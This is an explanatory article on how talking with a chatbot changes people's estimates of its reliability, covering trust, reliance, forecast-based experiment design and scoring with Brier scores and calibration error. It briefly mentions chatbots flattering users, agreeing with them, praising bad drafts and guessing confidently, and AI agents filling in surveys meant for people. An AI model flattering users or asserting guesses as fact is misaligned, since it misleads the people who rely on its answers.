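# How talking with an AI system changes people's estimates of its reliability

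## What an estimate of an AI system's reliability is

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to continue a passage plausibly. People who use a chatbot form a view of how often it is right and how it will behave, much of it from their conversations with it. Researchers in psychology and computer science have been testing whether these conversations make people's view more accurate or only make them more confident.

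A chatbot's errors are hard to see because they look like its correct answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, attributes this to the training objective, which rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. When the model has no answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and sounds sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual tests of models perpetuate the problem by giving higher scores for guessing than for expressing uncertainty.

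Many people now come across such errors. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information.

### Three things people estimate

Suppose a tenant in Glasgow asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent, and the chatbot names a period. She might wonder whether this answer is right, or how often the chatbot is right about tenancy law. She might also wonder how it would behave in situations she has not yet seen, for example whether it would abandon its answer if she objected, praise a bad draft of her letter to the landlord, or refuse to help with a formal complaint.

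Each of these estimates has its own ground truth, the recorded outcome used to check it. For the single answer, it is the law; for the success rate, a marked set of tenancy questions; and for behaviour, a record of what the chatbot did in that situation.

The tenant may have good grounds to think the chatbot is right nine times in ten and still have no idea whether this particular answer is right. The rate also depends on how narrowly she defines the kind of question she is asking. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes reliable answers to many of them, but where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave one broad answer as if it applied everywhere. A tenant in Glasgow who relied on the chatbots' general record would probably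 overestimate the chance of a correct answer to her own question.

Published success rates also need careful reading. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. In late 2026 the most accurate model on it was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and the remaining 9% only in part or not at all. The tenant already has an answer in front of her, so she needs to know how often the model was right when it answered outright, which was roughly 87% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

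Rates also go out of date. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) wanted questions that chatbots get wrong. They first tried a public collection of questions for which users had marked both of two competing answers as bad, but had to write their own because newer models could answer most of these.

A chatbot's future behaviour is harder to look up than its success rate, and asking the chatbot about itself may not help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models described their own behaviour, the descriptions fitted other models nearly as well.

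Researchers often call all this a "mental model". *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a user's understanding of a system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. The term can obscure what a study measured. Han and colleagues describe earlier work by Kelly and others, who asked people to estimate a success rate by predicting an AI system's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions. Han and colleagues' own participants had to judge single answers by choosing which machine-translated sentences a professional should redo, and someone could do well at either task and badly at the other.

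### Trust, reliance and forecast

The tenant's state of mind can show in three ways. She rates the chatbot 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, which expresses her trust, an attitude. She then relies on the chatbot, which is an action, by quoting the notice period in a letter to her landlord without looking it up. If someone had asked her beforehand for the chance that the answer was right, she might have given a forecast of 70%. A forecast is a probability given before the outcome is known.

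She may distrust chatbots in general, think this answer is more likely right than wrong, and act on it because the advice office is closed until Monday, all without contradicting herself.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automated machinery. Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, *Trust in automation*, concluded that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

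People also often use chatbots they do not trust. In a Gallup poll covered in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy, and 34% distrusted it. The poll does not show how many of those who distrusted it acted on what they read, so it is evidence about use more than about reliance. Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) provide more direct evidence of reliance. The students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway, in part because asking a human expert involved social barriers that asking a chatbot did not.

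A forecast is better than a trust rating or a measure of reliance for judging whether people's views of a system are accurate, because a forecast of 70% can be compared with what happened. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but a rating of 3 out of 7 corresponds to no particular rate of correct answers, so nobody can call it too high or too low by itself. They usually observe reliance directly, for example by recording how far a person moves an initial estimate towards the system's advice, a measure described in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022). But reliance also reflects things other than the person's belief about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which the decision to rely on a system depends on how likely people think it is to be right, how likely they think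 they are to be right themselves, and how bad a mistake would be. With records of real conversations, researchers have to guess even more, because the records show what users say next but largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

A single forecast and its outcome are weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, since something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Many forecasts together can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated person gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

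A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 tenancy questions right, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so their estimates don't help find the 20 errors. Another user might give every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 90%. These estimates separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but they greatly overstate the chance that the wrong ones are right.

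### Matching trust to what a machine can do

The idea that trust should match a machine's real ability predates chatbots and grew out of accidents. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and then ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of the benefit.

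Lee and See describe three aspects of the fit between trust and capability. "Calibration" is how well a person's level of trust matches the machine's capability. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. This is looser than the calibration of probabilities, because trust and capability have no common unit. "Resolution", which is related to discrimination, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable machines from less capable ones. "Specificity" is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its state at a particular moment. Specificity may matter most for chatbots, since the same program drafts letters, explains tenancy law and adds up rent arrears. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion of universal competence, in which success at one task raises people's expectations for tasks where the system is weak.

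According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust must also be caused by the machine's trustworthiness to count as appropriate. A user who trusts a good chatbot because of its attractive design has the right level of trust by luck, and will trust it just as much if it gets worse.

Researchers look in people's behaviour for the consequences of a mismatch between their trust in a system and its ability. Overreliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Some authors also use overreliance to mean handing over decisions that a person ought to keep, but the narrower sense is easier to measure. Measuring either failure requires knowing which advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises agreement as a measure because how often people agree with a system cannot reveal either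 failure.

Yazan and colleagues found both failures in the same experiment. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions with answers from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model much weaker than those of late 2026, and made about half of the answers wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, open a web search with one click, or consult any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to check. This difference depended mainly on participants' existing views of chatbots and less on the properties of the answers. Deliberately making so many answers wrong is a harsh test, so the result is better evidence that such habits exist than of how often they do harm in ordinary use.

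A person can overrely on a system in this case-by-case sense without holding a false belief about it. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, may do best to follow it every time, even though this means accepting wrong advice on one question in twenty.

### What a conversation could add

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). A conversation gives some information about at least performance and process. The tenant gets a sample of answers, some of which she can compare with what she knows, and reasons she can check for gaps. She may also notice hedges such as "this may differ in Scotland", which help her tell right answers from wrong ones if they appear more often beside the wrong ones. She can also check for consistency,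 without consulting another source, by asking the same question in other words. If the chatbot then gives a different notice period, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The same materials can mislead her. Her sample is small. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will give five correct answers in a row about one time in three. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will do so about three times in four, so five correct answers are only modest evidence that she has the better one. Her sample is also unlikely to be representative, because people can most easily test a chatbot on subjects they already know, but they need its help with unfamiliar ones. One sitting also doesn't show how answers vary from day to day, and Full Fact's daily questioning turned up a handful of clear inconsistencies over time.

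Users can also mistake polish for reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, orderly structure, assertive phrasing, a confident tone and models' tendency to agree with users among the features that lead to this mistake. In many conversations, users never find out which answers were right, so they count the wrong answers they accepted as successes. The experiments on feedback address how much it helps to learn the right answers afterwards.

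Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that open conversation carries a far richer signal than the fixed hints used in most earlier studies of advice. This could bring people's reliance on an adviser closer to its real accuracy by exposing its competence, or move it further away through rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

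When people become more confident in an AI system's answers, their estimates of its reliability may become more or less accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right on 75% of tenancy questions, and users put the chance of a correct answer at 70% before talking with it. If the conversation raises their estimate to 90% for every answer, they have become more confident and less accurate. If their estimate moves to 95% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, they have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A questionnaire that asked only how sure they felt about the correct answers would record a rise in both cases.

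## Designing a test of forecasts before and after a conversation

Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether talking with a chatbot gives tenants a more accurate idea of when the chatbot is right about tenancy law. The charity could write questions that the conversation will not cover and run the chatbot several times on each to measure how often it answers correctly. Tenants would forecast how well the chatbot does on these questions, then be randomly assigned to talk with it or do something else, and then forecast again. If the forecasts improve more among the tenants who talked with the chatbot, the conversation probably helped.

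### Writing the forecast question

A forecast that a chatbot is "good at tenancy law" is too vague to check. Players of the online game in Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) make more specific forecasts. They see a question and enter a probability between 0 and 1 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, will answer it correctly. Carlini warns that the game concerns GPT-4 as it was at launch and that current models probably behave very differently, so the charity should name one version of one chatbot. It should also fix the exact text it will send, whether the chatbot may search the web, and how it will mark the replies, for instance whether a notice period that applies only in England counts as correct for a tenant in Glasgow.

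Tenants could predict either whether the chatbot will be right or exactly what it will answer. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tried both with a 2016 model that answered questions about photographs. People new to the model correctly predicted whether it would succeed 62.66% of the time, not much better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. They predicted its exact answer 21.27% of the time, whereas always choosing its most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%. Other participants first practised on 50 examples and learned after each one what the model had done. They did about 13 percentage points better at predicting success and about 30 points better at predicting the exact answer.

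Predicting exact answers left people more room to learn because they could pick up the model's habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. But a chatbot's replies are paragraphs long, so the charity could only ask people to predict exact answers to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A tenant deciding whether to act on a reply also mainly needs to know whether it is right. The charity could reasonably ask mostly about correctness and add a few exact-answer questions to test whether people have learned the chatbot's habits.

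When asked to predict the model's exact answers, people may also report what they believe to be true instead of what they expect the model to say. If the model is usually right, someone who knows the law but nothing about the chatbot will score well. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that guessing the truth would do no better than chance. Their models were small programs that classified film reviews and people's incomes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead told participants to predict the "robot's" answer, not give their own. Participants can easily forget an instruction, so the charity could also collect each tenant's own answer and check whether it matches their prediction even when the chatbot is wrong.

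### Choosing the questions and running the model

A tenant who has already seen the chatbot's answer to a test question can remember it instead of predicting it. Hase and Bansal found this problem in three earlier studies of explanations, which used the same items to explain a model and to test people's predictions. In their own study, they used separate items for explaining and testing. They asked for predictions on the same test items before and after the explanations so that they would not mistake a change in difficulty for learning.

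If the charity uses the same questions before and after a free conversation, tenants can ask the chatbot those questions in between, a problem Hase and Bansal did not face. The charity can avoid this by writing two sets of questions of similar difficulty and randomly choosing which set each tenant sees first. It can also limit the conversation to one topic, such as repairs, and test forecasts on deposits and rent increases.

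The test questions should not be too remote from the conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them an answer to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. This was an efficient way to study how people generalise, but the average change in such a sample is a poor guide to ordinary use. The charity would do better to include both near and distant questions and report the results separately. Vafa and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical, unnamed model. That suits a study of how estimates change, but it means the forecasts cannot be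 scored against a single model's record.

The number of errors matters as well. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 questions, and the charity could then learn nothing about whether tenants can spot them. Researchers often avoid this by choosing material that includes more errors. In the translation experiment by Han and colleagues, 11 of the 16 passages contained a translation error that led to a wrong answer. But a tenant who forecasts 80% because the chatbot is right about 80% of the time in daily use will look badly overconfident on a selected set where it is right only half the time.

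The charity can use a random sample of tenants' real questions to measure calibration, and an additional set that the chatbot gets wrong more often to measure discrimination. Pretesting helps in choosing the additional set. Jones and colleagues tried their 30 questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average, with scores on individual questions ranging from 19% to 88%. That pretest measured difficulty only for people, so the charity must also try its questions on the chatbot, which may make errors on different questions than people do.

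Because a chatbot's answers vary, a single run may record a question as "right" when the chatbot gets it right only 70% of the time. Several runs give a rate that the charity can compare with a forecast. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and about 6 with fifty. The charity should do the runs around the time of the conversations, since companies update their chatbots.

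### Collecting and paying for forecasts

Giving a probability for each question is more work for participants than giving a single overall estimate, but it provides more information. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 crowd workers to estimate total scores on rounds of 12 trivia questions, both their own and those of another person or an AI system. The systems were language models available in January 2023. An estimate of 9 out of 12 is easy to check, but it cannot measure discrimination because it does not show which three questions the person expects the system to miss. A trust rating cannot measure discrimination or calibration.

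The charity needs the first round of forecasts because tenants arrive with expectations. In Kelly and colleagues' study, some participants never learned the real scores. Among them, those assessing an AI system put it an average of 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, while those assessing another person put that person only 0.8 points above themselves.

Asking twice could affect the second answer, since people may want to seem consistent. Studies of political surveys suggest this problem is small. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found across six studies that repeated questions made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) found a similar gain in precision, but slightly weaker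 effects, in six classic experiments on a total of 13,163 US adults. A tenant who has typed "80%" may stick to it more firmly than someone who has given a political opinion, and even a slight weakening matters when the expected effect is small. The charity could check for this by letting a randomly chosen group of tenants skip the first round.

Vafa and colleagues paid participants a flat $2.50, while Kelly and colleagues paid $7 plus up to $2 for estimates close to the system's real score. A bonus gives people a reason to think about each forecast, but the formula has to reward honest probabilities, as proper scoring rules do. A badly chosen reward can also change what people do without changing what they believe. Han and colleagues offered up to 12 points per passage, deducted points for each sentence sent to a professional translator, and deducted six points if the participant missed a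 critical error. Participants with only basic French tended to send more sentences as the task went on, which the researchers attributed to a wish to avoid the six-point penalty.

Bonuses also make cheating more attractive. A tenant at home can paste the test question into the chatbot and report the result instead of a forecast. Participants can even leave the whole survey to an AI agent. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes tests of such agents on a survey about people's understanding of AI. The survey included a visual-illusion question to catch bots and a question about whether the respondent had used AI tools. A charity that relied on similar checks could end up measuring an AI agent's expectations instead of a tenant's. Supervised sessions are safer but limit the number of participants. Hase and Bansal, who tested people in person, had 32.

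### Choosing what the other groups do

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything that precedes the conversation, including experience with chatbots and knowledge of the law. The meaning of a difference between the groups depends on what the comparison group does while the other group talks with the AI system.

The simplest comparison group has no contact with the chatbot and spends the same amount of time on an unrelated task. This measures the total effect of the conversation but does not show which part mattered. Adding a group that reads isolated answers chosen by the charity helps show this. If its forecasts improve as much as those of the tenants who talked, a sample of answers was enough and the exchange added nothing measurable. Jones and colleagues made a related comparison between conversations and one-line hints.

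The closest comparison group is people who read someone else's transcript. Each reader sees the same answers and errors as the tenant who had the conversation, but has not chosen the questions or followed up on weak answers. A difference between the groups would come from taking part in the conversation. But readers may skim, so the charity should check that they have read the transcript. It should also analyse each reader's results together with those of the tenant whose conversation they read, because the two are related.

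None of these comparisons fully separates learning about the chatbot from learning about the subject. A tenant who learns that Scottish rules differ from English ones may get better at guessing which questions are hard for anyone, and her forecasts will improve even if she has learned nothing specific to this chatbot. The charity could add a group that reads a leaflet on tenancy law. It could also ask everyone to forecast the answers of a second chatbot they have not used. If those forecasts improve just as much, the tenants have probably learned about the questions or about chatbots in general. Han and colleagues limited the role of outside knowledge by having a fixed question-answering program answer each question from the translated text, so participants could not score points by knowing the answer themselves.

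Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of whatever is being tested. In one of Hase and Bansal's tests, people studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but it could also come from seeing the examples a second time. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have separated the two effects. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) included such a control in its test of a display of a chatbot's internal state. One group had the same two chat sessions without the display.

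Timing also affects the result. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples by the time they made predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a design that reduces this problem by alternating between learning and testing. The charity could similarly alternate several short conversations with forecasts, although forecasts made a week later would be better evidence of what tenants remember when they next need advice.

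### Comparing the changes

Suppose the charity scores the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Difference between groups | | | 0.01 |

The control group improved by 0.02 without talking to the chatbot, perhaps because people used the probability scale more sensibly the second time. The conversation therefore accounts for 0.01, a third of the improvement in the group that had it. This effect is small but not trivial, since overestimating the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points on every question worsens the average score by the same amount.

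A common mistake is to test each group's change separately. The charity might find that the improvement of 0.03 is statistically significant and the improvement of 0.02 is not, and conclude that the conversation worked. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, show that this procedure can produce a false positive up to half the time with two groups. If the conversation does nothing and both groups improve equally through practice, by an amount that a significance test would detect half the time, then in half of such experiments one group's improvement will be significant and the other's will not. The charity should test the difference between the groups directly. The same objection applies to Karny and colleagues' suggestion that their display tempered overconfidence, which rests on a significant rise in confidence in the control group and no significant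 rise in the groups with the display.

Someone who scores badly in the first round was probably unlucky as well as poor at forecasting, and will tend to do better in the second whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A large improvement among the worst forecasters therefore doesn't show that they learned most. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. The charity would expect the same pattern in its control group.

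Regression to the mean can also distort the comparison between groups if one of them happens to start with worse scores. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?*, an article about pain trials with the same problem, recommends analysis of covariance. This method compares the groups' final scores after adjusting for each person's first score. It also gives more precise estimates than comparing raw changes.

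### How many people the test needs

Alimohamadi and Sepandi (2023), in *Analysis of covariance and sample size calculation for comparing means*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much they vary. The charity would have to estimate s from a pilot. If it were 0.06, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 565 people in each group. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting 0.02 would take only a quarter as many.

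Collecting forecasts before the conversation reduces the number of people needed. If people's first and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, analysis of covariance needs about 360 people per group, while a comparison of raw changes needs about 450. If the correlation is below 0.5, comparing raw changes needs more people than ignoring the first round. With analysis of covariance, a test with all four groups (conversation, no contact, isolated answers and transcripts) would need roughly 1,450 people in total to compare any two groups with this precision.

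Most experiments in this field are much smaller. Han and colleagues had 15 people in each of three conditions. With groups of that size and the same assumptions, the charity could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more in final scores, six times the effect in the example. Hase and Bansal's estimates of how much explanations helped had margins of error of around 9 percentage points, so most of their null results don't rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

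Asking each person more questions makes individual scores less noisy, but it cannot remove real differences between people. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. If 700 people all forecast the same 20 questions, the charity will learn a lot about those 20 and much less about tenancy law in general. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and questions when they calculated their margins of error.

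### Studying people who already use the system

A short experiment cannot reproduce months of use, so researchers also study people who already have that experience. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 199 scientists who used language models to write code, along with interviews with 14 users. The interviewees were typically confident that they could catch the models' errors, but logs of their work contained several cases where a model had introduced unintended behaviour into the code, which could affect the science.

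This is good evidence that experienced users can miss errors in real work, and an experiment with trivia questions could not have provided it. But it does not show that using the models made the scientists overconfident. They may have been just as confident before they started, and scientists who had bad experiences may have stopped using the models or ignored the invitation. The survey's purpose also required O'Brien to remove respondents who had never tried the tools, so there were no non-users to compare with.

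The charity could give its forecasting test to long-standing users to measure how accurate their expectations are. But if they did better than new users, the charity would not know whether they had learned from using the chatbot or whether people with accurate expectations were more likely to keep using it. To find out, it would need to recruit people who had not used the chatbot, test them, give a random half of them access, and test everyone again after several months.

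## Scoring forecasts for accuracy and confidence

After collecting the forecasts and marking the chatbot's answers, the charity has to reduce them to a few numbers. The choice matters, because a conversation can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another. Suppose a chatbot answers ten tenancy questions and gets six right. Before talking with it, a tenant gives each answer a 60% chance of being right. She then has one of two conversations, neither of which touches on the ten questions, and forecasts again:

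- After conversation A, she gives all ten answers a 90% chance.
- After conversation B, she gives six answers a 90% chance, and five of them are right. She gives the other four a 30% chance, and one of them is right.

### The Brier score

To calculate the tenant's Brier score, the charity counts each right answer as an outcome of 1 and each wrong one as 0:

Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² ÷ number of forecasts

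Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is always certain and always wrong. Before the conversation, each right answer adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the tenant's total and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, so her score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24. After conversation A, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so her score worsens to 0.33. After conversation B, her score improves to 0.162.

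The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they expected. His version counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice those in use today. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on today's scale, while saying 20% every time scores 0.22. Knowing the overall rate therefore improves a forecaster's score even if they cannot pick out the rainy days. The tenant is in this position before her conversation, because she knows the chatbot's exact success rate but nothing about the individual answers.

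If the charity has run the chatbot several times on each question, it can average the score over the runs. When the chatbot gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 on average. The gap between 80% and 70% accounts for 0.01 of this. The other 0.21 is unavoidable because the chatbot's answers vary between runs.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe, and "strictly proper" if anything else makes the expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory, but for the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Suppose the tenant believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and she states a forecast f. The score she should expect is

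0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

Her lowest possible expected score is 0.21, which she gets only if she states 70%. Stating 90% raises it to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30.

The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, although it looks simpler. With the same belief, the tenant would expect a difference of 0.42 if she honestly forecast 70% and only 0.30 if she claimed certainty, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating. It would also reverse the verdict on conversation A. Her average absolute difference falls from 0.48 to 0.42, so a charity using this rule would conclude that A had made her forecasts more accurate.

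A badly designed payment can weaken the incentive to report honest beliefs, even when the underlying score is proper. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an image-recognition program's predictions about skin lesions, and offered a bonus to the 10% who best estimated its accuracy. Because reaching the top 10% takes an exceptional result, people can improve their chances by making forecasts bolder than their real beliefs, even though this worsens their expected score. Paying each person according to their own Brier score avoids this problem.

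Researchers sometimes report a "skill score", which is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast. If the reference forecast is 60% for every answer, the tenant's skill score is −0.375 after conversation A and 0.325 after conversation B. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. The charity can report skill scores but should not base payments on them.

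### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A single score does not show whether the tenant chose the wrong percentages or failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that separates the two:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

To calculate the parts, the charity groups together all the answers that received the same forecast.

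- **Miscalibration** is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and the share of its answers that were right.
- **Discrimination** is the average squared difference between the share right in each group and the share right overall.
- **Base uncertainty** is the share right overall multiplied by the share wrong.

Both averages weight each group by its size. Meteorologists usually call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The word "reliability" is confusing here because a high value means poor calibration, and because it describes the forecasts, not the chatbot.

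After conversation B, 83.3% of the answers in the 90% group were right, and 25% of those in the 30% group. The parts are:

- miscalibration = 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.833)² + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.25)² = 0.0037
- discrimination = 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.6)² = 0.0817
- base uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The three terms give a score of 0.0037 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.162. After conversation A there is only one group, so discrimination is zero. Miscalibration is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and the score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Conversation A made the tenant more confident but taught them nothing about which answers to believe.

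Siegert gives an easier way to interpret the parts in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. If we corrected the tenant's forecasts after conversation B by replacing each 90% with 83.3% and each 30% with 25%, her score would fall from 0.162 to 0.158. This small improvement is the miscalibration. The corrected forecasts beat a flat 60% forecast by 0.240 − 0.158, which is the discrimination.

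Base uncertainty is the score someone would get by always stating the true overall rate, so it serves as a benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its score is lower than this benchmark, which means that discrimination outweighs miscalibration. By this standard, the tenant's forecasts are useful after conversation B, but after conversation A they are worse than always stating 60%.

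The discrimination part is seriously flawed because it does not depend on whether the higher forecasts went to the right answers or the wrong ones. Suppose the tenant got conversation B backwards and gave 30% to the group with five right answers out of six and 90% to the group with one out of four. Her discrimination would still be 0.0817. The mistake appears only in the miscalibration, which rises to 0.34 and takes her score to 0.498. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case of someone who gives every right answer 0% and every wrong answer 100% and still gets the highest possible discrimination.

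The split also fails when people give many different percentages. If the tenant gave a different figure for each of her ten answers, every group would contain one answer, the share right in each group would be 0 or 1, and her discrimination would be 0.24, the maximum, whichever figures she gave. The charity can prevent this by offering a short list of percentages and having people forecast many questions. It can also sort nearby figures into bins, but then the three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if it calculates them as differences between scores, as Siegert describes.

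### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

The simplest measure of overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of answers that were right. The tenant's overconfidence is 0 at the start, 0.30 after conversation A, and 0.06 after conversation B, when her average forecast is 66%. A negative value would mean she underestimated the chatbot.

This measure is easy to explain and needs fewer forecasts than the others, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. The tenant who got conversation B backwards has an average forecast of 54%, so she appears only slightly underconfident, although she trusts most of the wrong answers and doubts most of the right ones.

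Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids some of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − share right|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. After conversation A, the tenant's ECE is 0.30. After conversation B, it is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06, provided the 90% and 30% forecasts are in different bins. For the tenant who got everything backwards, it is 0.58.

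ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If a single bin covered every forecast, the backwards tenant's ECE would be only 0.06. Very narrow bins can instead make ECE too high. Suppose that after conversation B the tenant had given ten slightly different figures, averaging 90% and 30% in the two groups. With a separate bin for each figure, her ECE would be about 0.30 instead of 0.06, because the accuracy in a bin with one answer is either 0% or 100%, which can't match a forecast in between.

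A worked example by Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, has the same problem. She calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions by an image classifier, using five bins. With ten bins it is about 0.18, or 0.24 if a prediction of exactly 70% goes into the higher bin instead of the lower one. People like round numbers, so this choice could affect many of the charity's forecasts. The charity would do better to put the bin edges at 65%, 75% and so on.

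*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the bias in a similar measure becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of forecasts. It mentions a suggestion to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of forecasts, which would mean about ten bins for 1,000 forecasts and two bins for ten forecasts.

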